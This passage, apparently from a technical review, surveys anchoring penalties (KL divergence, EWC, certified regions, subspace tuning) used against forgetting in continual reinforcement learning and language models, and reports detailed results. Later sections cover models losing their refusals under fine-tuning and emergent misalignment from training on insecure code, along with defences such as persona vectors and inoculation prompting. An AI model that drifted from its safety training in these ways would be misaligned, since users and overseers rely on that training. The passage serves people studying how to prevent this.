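The penalties are also computed on different inputs. Li and Hoiem used the new task's images, which stay the same throughout training. The reinforcement-learning penalty is usually computed on the situations the learning policy reaches, so its inputs change as the agent learns. If the agent stops reaching some situation, the penalty no longer keeps its behaviour there close to the reference model's.

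Li and Hoiem used a rolling anchor, replacing the reference with the latest model before each new task. Language-model fine-tuning usually keeps one frozen reference for a whole training run, but a developer who starts another run must decide whether to keep that reference or replace it with the latest model.

### Why a rolling anchor doesn't bound drift

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms replace the reference at every update. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) describes a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, that penalizes the KL divergence from the policy at the start of the current update. This guards against a single update ruining the policy, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many updates.

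For example, suppose a policy chooses a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and training can change only the mean. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared distance between their means, so an update that moves the mean by 0.2 produces a divergence of 0.02 nats. Fifty such updates in the same direction move the mean by 10. The final policy is then 50 nats from the first, although the fifty divergences between successive policies add up to only 1 nat. If each update instead moved the mean up or down at random, the expected divergence from the first policy would also be 1 nat. A rolling anchor is therefore weakest when the data keep moving the policy in the same direction, as the data from CodeBot's users do.

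The reweighting formula leads to the same problem, because with a rolling anchor each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded action by exp(r/β). In the earlier example with β = 1, the action's probability rises from 1% to 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. Ten rounds with a rolling anchor have the same effect as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong. With a fixed anchor, the probability would stay at 2.7% after the first round.

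The code-completion system Cursor Tab learns from its users by reinforcement learning in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours, according to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026). At that rate, an agent would go through fifty updates in three to four days.

*Progress & Compress* reports a test on a long sequence of tasks, in which a network learned to recognise the characters of 50 alphabets one after another. Learning without Forgetting protected the first alphabet very well for up to five tasks, but less well as more were added. After all 50, average accuracy was 62% with Learning without Forgetting, 70% with online EWC and 26% with no protection. Accumulated drift in the recorded outputs could explain the decline, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

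A fixed anchor also has a drawback. In a test on digit images with rearranged pixels, the same paper compared the original EWC, which has fixed anchors, with online EWC, which has a rolling one. The original version retained earlier tasks better when training on each task was short, but with 10,000 steps per task, holding on to the early weights made the most recent tasks harder to retain.

### Anchoring to several past policies

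Kaplanis and colleagues tried a compromise between the two kinds of anchor. Their agent acts with one network, but training also maintains a chain of seven hidden networks, each of which is a policy. Penalties pull neighbouring networks in the chain toward each other. Each network is also penalised for moving away from its previous state, and this penalty is four times stronger at each step down the chain. The penalty on the last network is therefore about 16,000 times as strong as the penalty on the first, so the last network follows the agent's behaviour very slowly. The method doesn't require information about when one task ends and another begins.

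They tested the new agent on simulated robots that alternated between two similar tasks, switching every million steps for 20 million steps. On average, it did better than every version of PPO they tried. The difference was clearest for a humanoid robot, where no version of PPO learned both tasks but the new agent kept improving on each. There were only three runs per setting.

In another test, two simulated robots wrestled, and each trained only against the latest version of itself. Kaplanis and colleagues then matched the final agents against their own earlier versions. Kaplanis and colleagues' agents beat nearly all of their earlier versions, while PPO agents with a weak KL penalty lost to a significant share of theirs. PPO agents with a stronger penalty showed little forgetting but were worse than Kaplanis and colleagues' agents at every stage of training. A rolling anchor can evidently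 reduce forgetting if the penalty is strong enough, but in this test it also slowed learning.

Using KL divergence to penalize each network's movement from its previous state worked better with the learning policy as the first argument than with PPO's usual order, particularly when tasks alternated. However, Kaplanis and colleagues saw similar overall benefits with either order and did not establish why one worked better.

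When tested alone, even the slowest hidden networks quickly got worse at a task once training switched to the other. The chain had helped the agent learn both tasks, but it did not contain a working copy of the old policy. This may be because the penalties compare the networks' actions only in situations that the acting network reaches, so nothing keeps a hidden network competent elsewhere. A developer who wants to be able to return to a vetted policy would still have to store a frozen copy.

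### The situations where the penalty applies

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of anchor inputs matters for agents. They took policies that already had useful skills and trained them further on a longer task. An agent often needs its old skills only late in the task, and it can lose them while learning the early part.

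The experiments compared two output penalties, kickstarting and behavioural cloning, and one weight penalty, EWC. Both output penalties use the same forward KL divergence from the same fixed policy, but kickstarting computes it in situations that the learning policy reaches, while behavioural cloning computes it in stored situations from the original training.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one attempt. The starting policy could do only the last two stages. With plain fine-tuning, it forgot them while learning the first two and ended up no better than an agent trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, the agent completed all four stages 80% of the time. EWC also beat plain fine-tuning, but by less.

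Kickstarting failed completely on this test. Early in training, the agent encountered only the hammering and pushing stages. The starting policy was useless in those stages, and the penalty held the agent to it. The penalty didn't directly protect performance in the later stages because the agent wasn't reaching them.

The methods ranked differently in NetHack, a game about exploring randomly generated dungeons. The starting policy imitated a strong rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points, but it rarely got past the first level. Plain fine-tuning made this policy worse. Kickstarting raised the score to over 10,000, twice the previous best for a neural network. Behavioural cloning came second, and EWC did poorly. Since the starting policy already behaved sensibly in the early levels, keeping the agent close to it there helped.

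Even in NetHack, kickstarting preserved one skill poorly. Some deeper levels contain a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. The agent didn't reach this puzzle early in training, so kickstarting could not protect its ability to solve it. Behavioural cloning's stored situations included the puzzle, so the agent rehearsed it throughout training.

Montezuma's Revenge, another video game, shows that retention can come at the expense of learning. The starting policy could play from the seventh room onward, and fine-tuning began in the first. The agent's success rate in the seventh room stayed close to its original level with both EWC and behavioural cloning, but dropped considerably with plain fine-tuning. But EWC's overall score levelled off below that of plain fine-tuning, while behavioural cloning ended with a higher score than either.

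The usual reinforcement-learning objective resembles kickstarting because it applies the penalty in the states the learning policy visits. For an agent whose safety training covers rare requests, the experiments support adding a penalty on stored prompts. But Wołczyk and colleagues measured success only on the new, longer task and did not test models with more than a billion parameters. They also warn that penalties can hold an agent back if the starting policy is poor, and that it may be hard to identify the states where that policy's behaviour is worth preserving.

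### How much new learning a weight penalty prevents

In the original Atari experiments, EWC let one agent learn several games. *Progress & Compress* measured how well agents with this protection learn a new game. After learning between one and five other games, agents with EWC or online EWC reached 49% to 57% of the score of an agent trained on the new game alone, while agents with plain fine-tuning reached 98% to 125%. But on very similar 3D mazes, practice on seven mazes helped an agent with online EWC learn the eighth, though less than it helped an agent with plain fine-tuning.

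The paper's own method avoids much of this drawback by separating learning from storage. One network learns the new game without any penalty. Distillation then copies its policy into a second network, where online EWC protects older skills. If reset before each game, the learning network did about 25% to 29% better on a new game than an agent trained only on that game. When the agents returned to each of six games five times, the storage network did much better than EWC on several games and about the same or slightly worse on the rest. For a deployed agent, this design would let a developer test what the first network had learned before copying it, although the paper did not use it that way.

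*Progress & Compress* also rescales the Fisher values so that each task has equal weight. The paper's reason is that EWC would otherwise favour tasks with more deterministic policies, because small weight changes affect those policies more. This is true of a policy that picks numbers from a narrow normal distribution, but the opposite is true of a choice between refusing and complying, as the earlier refusal example showed. Rescaling across tasks wouldn't correct this if the same task includes both confident and uncertain choices.

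### Keeping a safety constraint while learning

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether methods that reduce forgetting also preserve safe behaviour. In two of their tests, a simulated cheetah or ant has to run without exceeding a speed limit while it loses and regains legs. The third test builds on Continual World, a 2021 benchmark in which a robot arm learns ten tasks in sequence. They found most of those tasks too hard for their algorithms to learn reliably in the time allowed, so they used three easier ones and placed a mug of coffee in the way. The safety cost is the time spent over the speed limit in the first two tests and how far the mug tips in the third.

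The table gives averages over five runs. Forgetting is the drop in performance when the agent returns to a task, relative to what it had originally gained. "Safe EWC" is EWC with five times the safety cost subtracted from the reward.

| Test and method | Reward or success rate | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| Cheetah, PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
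| Cheetah, Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| Ant, PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| Ant, PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Ant, Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Robot arm, PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| Robot arm, PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Robot arm, Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

EWC alone did not make the agents safer. This is unsurprising, because their reward ignored safety and EWC preserves whatever the agent has learned, including unsafe behaviour such as running too fast. An agent anchored to a vetted model would at least start from acceptable behaviour. When the reward included safety, unsafe behaviour fell sharply, but the robot arm rarely completed its tasks. Its low forgetting score is therefore weak evidence of retention, because it had learned little to forget.

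Coursey and colleagues also tried making EWC selective, by giving less importance to weights that mattered mainly in unsafe moments. Safety costs stayed about as high as with ordinary EWC. In another variant, they added the safety cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. This variant's published results are identical to those of PPO with ordinary EWC. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the added term was too weak, but it may have had no effect. A recorded cost doesn't depend on the current weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

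Constrained policy optimization is designed to limit safety costs during learning, yet the robot arm's safety costs jumped when its task changed from the faucet to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again the second time it encountered the button. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but its success rate was 14%, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimization. A change of task can therefore lead an agent to break a rule that still applies, so a developer would need to check for violations as soon as an agent starts a new task.

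### Replacing the price with a limit

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, 2026) proposes CertAlign, which uses a hard constraint instead of a penalty. It finds a region of weights in which every policy provably keeps the old behaviour, and restricts later training to that region.

A model with a single weight, the log-odds of refusing a harmful request, shows how a certified region differs from a penalty. To refuse at least 99% of the time, the model needs a weight of at least 4.6. If users reward it for complying, a penalty lets the weight fall further as the reward grows, but with a certified region, training can't lower the weight below 4.6, however large the reward.

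Anisimov and colleagues tested CertAlign on Frozen Lake, a small grid game, and Lunar Lander, a simple landing simulation. They report that it was the only method that preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice while learning something new. Both environments are far simpler than the settings in which a language model operates. The developer would also have to specify which behaviour to preserve, precisely enough to prove something about it, and this is much harder for an agent's values than for its moves on a grid.

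### Large robot models that forget little without a penalty

Most of the agents above used small networks. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and control a robot. They trained their main model, which has about 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on five simulated tasks in sequence, such as moving a bowl to a plate from various places. The KL coefficient was zero, so no penalty tied the model to a reference. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers that determine a change to them.

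The table shows average success rates over the five tasks after training, with the average drop since learning each task in parentheses. A negative drop means performance improved.

| Set of tasks | Before training | Plain sequential training | EWC | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowls in different places | 56.9% | 81.2% (0.3) | 66.1% (0.7) | 85.8% |
| Different objects | 55.6% | 93.2% (1.0) | 82.6% (0.1) | 95.7% |
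| Longer tasks | 83.0% | 89.8% (−2.4) | 86.6% (0.8) | 90.5% |

EWC had almost no forgetting to prevent, and it made the model learn less. Plain training also preserved skills that the model was not practising. The model's success rate on five other bowl tasks, which it never trained on, rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Forgetting stayed low when Hu and colleagues changed the camera angles, the task order or the model, and when they extended the sequence to 30 tasks.

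They then removed one ingredient at a time. When the model learned by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, average success on earlier tasks dropped by 79 points. Without LoRA, the drop was 41 points. The average success of a network with only 12 million parameters fell from 67% before training to 13% afterwards. In all three cases, success on the untrained tasks fell to about 1% or less.

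Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of reinforcement learning to the model learning from its own actions. Training then mostly shifts probability among actions the model already takes, whereas demonstrations can force it toward actions it would almost never take. Studies of language models have reported a similar effect. LoRA's contribution is less certain because Hu and colleagues kept the same learning rate when they trained all the weights, and a rate that suits LoRA may be too high for full training.

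These results weaken the case for a penalty against accidental forgetting in large agents, but the tasks were unusually compatible. The model could already do each one some of the time, and success at one never required failure at another. By contrast, CodeBot's users reward it for abandoning its earlier caution. Learning from its own actions does little to prevent this, because even a cautious agent sometimes complies with a doubtful request, and each reward for complying makes it more likely to comply again.

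## Do the penalties preserve the abilities of large language models?

A language model can generate text that resembles its own training data, so a developer can compute an output penalty on familiar inputs without storing that data or training a separate generator. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with good results, but other studies from 2025 and 2026 found that KL penalties did little to reduce forgetting in language models or made it worse. One possible explanation is that the penalty works only when the trainer computes it on inputs that resemble the earlier training data.

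### Penalties on self-generated text

Before fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model and sample text from it. They then minimize

total loss = loss on the new text + λ × KL(reference‖learning model) on the sampled text

The KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). Penalizing this divergence is Robins's pseudorehearsal with realistic inputs.

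A trainer could instead mix the samples into the new data and train on them in the usual way, by raising the probability of each token that appears. For text x sampled from the reference model, the average of this loss is

average of −ln p(x) = KL(reference‖learning model) + constant

where p is the learning model's probability for the text. The two methods push in the same direction on average, but the usual loss is noisier. Suppose the reference gives the next word as A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the learning model still agrees exactly. The KL penalty then has no effect. The usual loss treats whichever word came up as the only right answer, so it pushes A's raw score up by 0.3 after a sample of A and down by 0.7 after a sample of B. These pushes cancel over many samples, but not in a small batch.

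In one test, a model with 205 million parameters was trained on 30 billion tokens of general web text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The KL penalty with λ = 10 led to the least forgetting of any method, and it worked as well on self-generated text as on the original data. Using the usual loss on the same texts limited forgetting almost as much. LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more, although it had greatly reduced forgetting in Hu and colleagues' robot models.

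The largest model in the study was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. Marek and colleagues trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Chat models normally respond to a user's request, but when given only the marker that opens a document, this one produced text like its pretraining data, such as the beginning of a medical abstract or a few lines of Python. A KL penalty on these samples almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, as did a KL penalty on another developer's pretraining data. Ordinary training on that developer's data increased forgetting, perhaps because the model had to learn the new text instead of just keeping its predictions the same.

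The penalty can fail if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues compared two models of 6 million parameters, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. Both then learned Spanish under a KL penalty. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could learn it only by losing some English. Developers often train small models on a lot of text to make them cheap to run, so this limit may matter in practice. An agent that keeps learning for years might also use up its spare capacity, and its developer would then have to choose between new knowledge and old.

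Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and only one new task. The Llama test also measured knowledge the model had probably acquired in pretraining. Samples that resemble pretraining text may not protect behaviour the model learned later, such as how to respond to users.

### Penalties on the new task's answers

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, got much worse results with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on worked answers to finance questions (the FinQA dataset) or science questions, with a reverse KL penalty toward the original model computed only on the tokens of those answers.

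The table shows accuracy in percent. The old abilities are graduate-level science questions (GPQA), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and following formatting instructions (IFEval).

| Task and λ | New task | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Average of old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 58.1 | 59.7 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 85.8 | 78.0 |
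| Finance, 0 | 73.4 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 41.8 | 24.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Finance, 0.001 | 73.4 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 43.5 | 24.4 | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| Finance, 0.01 | 71.3 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 42.0 | 17.7 | 26.6 | 21.3 |
| Finance, 0.1 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Science, 0.001 | 81.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| Science, 0.01 | 79.7 | 46.5 | 55.0 | 93.5 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Science, 0.1 | 75.9 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 51.9 | 64.3 |

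On finance, the strongest penalty reduced new learning, and the model kept less than half as much of its old ability as it did without any penalty. A penalty that worked as intended shouldn't increase forgetting, so unstable training may have contributed. On science, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the programming score but slightly lowered most of the others.

Chavan and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't prevent forgetting. Their evidence is weaker for science, where this comparison has no run with λ = 0. In their main experiments, unpenalized training on science lowered the model's score on old abilities by 25.5 points, compared with 13.7 to 17.9 points for the penalized runs in the table. The model's starting scores differ between the two sets of results (81.0 and 78.0), so the evaluations can't have been identical. Still, the penalty may have prevented some of the forgetting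 caused by training on science.

These results fit the idea that the anchor inputs explain the conflict, but the two studies also differ in the direction and strength of their KL penalties. Marek and colleagues used forward KL, with λ = 10 in their test with mathematical text. Chavan and colleagues used reverse KL at strengths of 0.1 or less. Reverse KL does little to restore behaviour that has nearly disappeared.

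### The same old inputs with both directions of KL

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two directions on the same kind of anchor inputs. Three Qwen3 models first learned mathematics by reinforcement learning and then learned to chat. The training algorithm was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. During chat training, the penalty applied only to prompts from 512 old mathematics problems.

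The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests, followed by the chat score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers). The last row is for CoKL, a narrower penalty that compares only the correct answers.

| Penalty | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
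| Reverse KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

Forward KL prevented about three quarters of the loss in mathematics in the two smaller models and just under half in the largest. It noticeably lowered the chat score only in the smallest model. Reverse KL was nearly as good in the smallest model but much worse in the middle one. With reverse KL, the largest model scored 23.6% in mathematics, far below the 56.0% it scored with no penalty.

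Using old inputs is therefore not enough to make a penalty work. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the forward penalty had a strength of 1 and the reverse penalty had a strength of 0.001. These values had worked best for the middle model, and the experimenters also used them for the other two. But a penalty that is too weak should have little effect, so weakness alone can't explain why the largest model did worse with reverse KL than without it.

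The penalties also slowed training. For the smallest model, the first training step took 205 seconds without a penalty and 310 seconds with forward KL, partly because the mathematics problems need long answers.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used KL divergence to predict forgetting rather than to prevent it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and used no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They measured how well the models retained unrelated abilities.

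At the same new-task accuracy, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old ability than supervised fine-tuning did. The gap was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses on other tasks.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem, in which they could train a network to completion many times. They first trained a simple network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it to identify whether a digit was even or odd, which it could do by answering with any digit of the same parity. For a 4, for example, 2, 4 and 8 were all correct answers. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

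Forgetting closely followed the forward KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task's inputs. A single curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the network had learned by reinforcement or from labels. In the language models, the figure was 71%. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting less consistently.

Like Hu and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues think that reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model because the model learns from its own answers. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The always-correct policy closest to the original in reverse KL keeps the two answers in the same ratio, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its divergence from the original is ln(1/0.4), about 0.92 nats. If a supervised dataset contains only the second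 answer, a model that learns to give only that answer is also always correct, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1), about 2.30 nats.

The digit experiment supports this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they used supervised training on the outputs of a network that had learned by reinforcement, the newly trained network forgot as little as that one had. The advantage therefore came from which answers the network learned, not from the reinforcement algorithm.

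A developer could use this result to monitor a deployed agent, because the measurement needs only new inputs and a copy of the vetted model. But a quantity that predicts forgetting across ordinary training runs may stop predicting it once training penalizes that quantity directly. Training may then keep the model's outputs steady on the new inputs while they change on others.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always keep a model close enough to its starting point to prevent forgetting, either. In the mathematics-then-chat experiment, the smallest of the three models lost 91% of its mathematics accuracy under unpenalized GRPO, the middle one lost 40%, and the largest lost 20%.

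### The reply in "RL Forgets!"

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies understated how much models forget under reinforcement learning by using old or very similar tasks. A model may have seen old datasets in pretraining, which would make the skills they test easier to retain. Luo and colleagues chose five datasets released in 2025, covering medical images, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts, and trained models on each in turn. The models accept both images and text.

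The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' method.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
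| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it still caused a lot. With plain GRPO, final accuracy on navigation was 15%, below the 21% the model had scored before any training.

The KL penalty here is the usual reverse one, computed on the current task's inputs. Luo and colleagues report that, across three model sizes, it consistently reduced new learning without consistently improving final accuracy. On this model, however, it prevented about 40% of the drop and reduced new learning by less than a point. A penalty on new inputs can therefore help, and one on old inputs doesn't always, so the choice of inputs explains at most part of the conflict. None of these studies tests a forward KL penalty on new inputs alone, which would help separate the effect of the inputs from that of the direction of the KL.

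Luo and colleagues describe Shenfeld and colleagues as crediting the KL penalty for some of reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting. This is a misreading, since Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. The real disagreement is over where to measure drift. Luo and colleagues prove that the change in average reward on an old task can be no larger than

B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average forward KL per token on the old task. The proof first limits the change in reward by the difference between the two models' probabilities for whole answers. It then limits that difference by the KL divergence for a whole answer, which is H × D.

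The bound justifies measuring drift on old tasks, but it gives little assurance for long answers. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 500 tokens, the bound allows accuracy to fall by as much as 16 points at an average divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, and by as much as 100 points at 0.004 nats.

### Restricting the weights instead

Since old data may be unavailable, CPO uses a weight penalty. After each task, it finds the weights that moved most in each part of the network and adds them to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalizes the absolute movement of those weights from their latest values. Luo and colleagues use movement as a rough substitute for the Fisher information, because policy-gradient training tends to move sensitive weights further. Measuring movement requires only copies of the model from before and after a task, whereas EWC requires extra gradients.

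The form of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of weights. Penalizing the absolute movement of the selected weights gave a final accuracy of 67.3%. Penalizing their squared movement, as EWC does, gave 57.4%, and penalizing the absolute movement of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%. GSPO with no weight penalty scored 55.9%. To see why the form matters, suppose the new task pulls on a weight with a steady force g. A squared penalty, (λ/2)δ², lets the weight move by δ = g/λ, so every protected weight shifts a little. An absolute penalty, λ|δ|, holds the weight still if g is smaller than λ. Luo and colleagues suggest that many small shifts add up to forgetting, which is also how Li and Hoiem explained the weak results of their plain weight penalty.

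The squared version treated all protected weights alike, so it was not a test of EWC. The experiments on Liu and Chang's image-and-text model and Hu and colleagues' robot models were closer tests, and EWC did poorly in both.

CPO also raised the model's average on 11 outside benchmarks from 59.5% to 64.3%, while GSPO lowered it to 50.9%. But the average hides a loss on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.4% under CPO.

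Chavan and colleagues go further and forbid some weight changes altogether. A weight matrix can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix responds along them. Their method, Subspace Tuning, freezes the strongest 99% of these directions by removing any part of an update that would alter them. They assume that a model's existing abilities depend mostly on the strongest directions, so the method doesn't need old data.

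The table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average on old abilities, which was 81.0% before training. The method in the last column recalculates the protected directions from the current weights every ten steps.

| New task | Supervised fine-tuning | Subspace Tuning, fixed | Subspace Tuning, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 77.6 / 55.5 | 80.1 / 80.0 | 84.0 / 80.2 |
| Finance | 72.3 / 23.7 | 73.0 / 82.3 | 75.3 / 75.7 |
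| Pathology | 80.4 / 34.7 | 77.3 / 77.2 | 82.1 / 72.3 |
| Medicine | 72.9 / 36.3 | 72.4 / 78.9 | 76.6 / 71.2 |

With fixed directions, the model lost at most 3.8 points of old ability and usually learned about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. Recalculating the directions helped it learn more, but on three of the four tasks it lost five to eight more points of old ability. This is the same trade-off as between a fixed and a rolling anchor, even though each rolling step here covered only ten updates.

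Subspace Tuning also kept the models two to four times closer to the original in KL divergence on general text, although it never penalized KL. Low divergence on familiar text and good retention went together, as Marek and colleagues' results would suggest. However, Chavan and colleagues used the same learning rate with and without their method, and they acknowledge that the best rate may differ. Ordinary fine-tuning might have caused less forgetting at a lower learning rate.

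### The cost of an imperfect reference

A penalty toward a reference model preserves its mistakes as well as its abilities. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proves this for a model that receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the penalty on the same prompts. Let q be the reference's chance of being correct and z the learning model's. The previous section's formulas for the best policy multiply every correct answer's probability by one factor and every wrong answer's by another, so only z changes. With forward KL, this gives

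z = [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2

With reverse KL, the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of being correct by exp(1/β). In both cases, the best policy's probability of being correct, z, is higher than the reference's, q, but the penalty keeps it below 1.

Suppose the reference model is right 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 97% with forward KL and more than 99.99% with reverse KL. At β = 1, it is 84% with forward KL and 86% with reverse KL. At β = 10, it is 72% with either. The penalty therefore greatly reduces the best possible accuracy only when it is strong relative to the reward, which is also when it protects the model's existing abilities most.

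This proof doesn't explain the poor results of reverse KL in the experiments. At the penalty strength of 0.001 used there, the proof predicts practically no harm. The experiments also computed the penalty on mathematics prompts and the reward on chat prompts, whereas the proof assumes that both use the same prompts.

CoKL avoids the cost by comparing only how each model divides its probability among correct answers:

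penalty = KL(reference's correct answers‖learning model's correct answers)

Each set of probabilities is rescaled to add up to 1, so the model can become more accurate without a penalty. In the experiments, CoKL preserved about as much mathematical ability as full forward KL and gave slightly better chat scores. The difference in chat scores was large only for the smallest model (74.4 against 67.6).

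The same rescaling creates a problem for anchoring an agent, because the penalty as defined above stays at zero if the model becomes less accurate but still divides its correct answers in the same proportions. An agent that went from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 10% would receive no penalty if its refusals kept the same mix of wordings. The version used in training partly corrects for this by training the model toward the reference's correct answers when none of the model's sampled answers to a prompt is correct. CoKL also needs a reliable way to check which answers are correct, which is available for mathematics but not for most of the judgments an agent makes.

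## Do the penalties preserve a language model's safety training?

A language model can lose its safety training while keeping most of its abilities, so good scores in mathematics or programming after an update don't show that the model will still refuse a dangerous request. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just 10 to 100 harmful examples could badly weaken a model's refusals, as Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) recount in *Learning to Stay Safe*. In Goel and colleagues' own tests, even fine-tuning on harmless instructions and answers did some damage.

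Betley and colleagues described a broader failure in 2025. They trained models to answer programming requests with code that had hidden security flaws, and the models also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from the loss of refusals, in which a model only becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

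Even fine-tuning on harmless data can cause emergent misalignment, though much less often, so forgetting may explain part of it. A penalty that keeps the model close to its safety-trained version ought to limit both the forgetting and the misalignment. Experiments with such penalties are the closest available test of the anchoring proposal.

### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers. The datasets covered insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used LoRA and made one pass over 5,400 examples. The KL penalty compared the learning model's predictions with the original model's on those same examples, so its anchor inputs came from the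 new task, as in Learning without Forgetting.

They compared this with several other defences. One penalizes the squared distance between the old and new models' internal features. Another, persona vectors, adds a direction associated with "evil" answers to the model's features during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting aims for the same effect with a written instruction to be malicious, which the trainer removes after training.

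The remaining defences mix other examples into the training data, as replay does. In the simple version, the trainer adds a random 5% of ordinary helpful answers. In the selected version, the trainer first makes some models misaligned on purpose, then picks answers that are much less likely under those models than under the original model. This version excludes refusals because adding many of them made answers to general questions less coherent.

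To measure emergent misalignment, Kaczér and colleagues asked the model eight general questions in three formats each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. They also asked new questions on the same subject as the training data, to see how well the model had learned the harmful behaviour in that data.

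The table shows results for the smaller model, averaged over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
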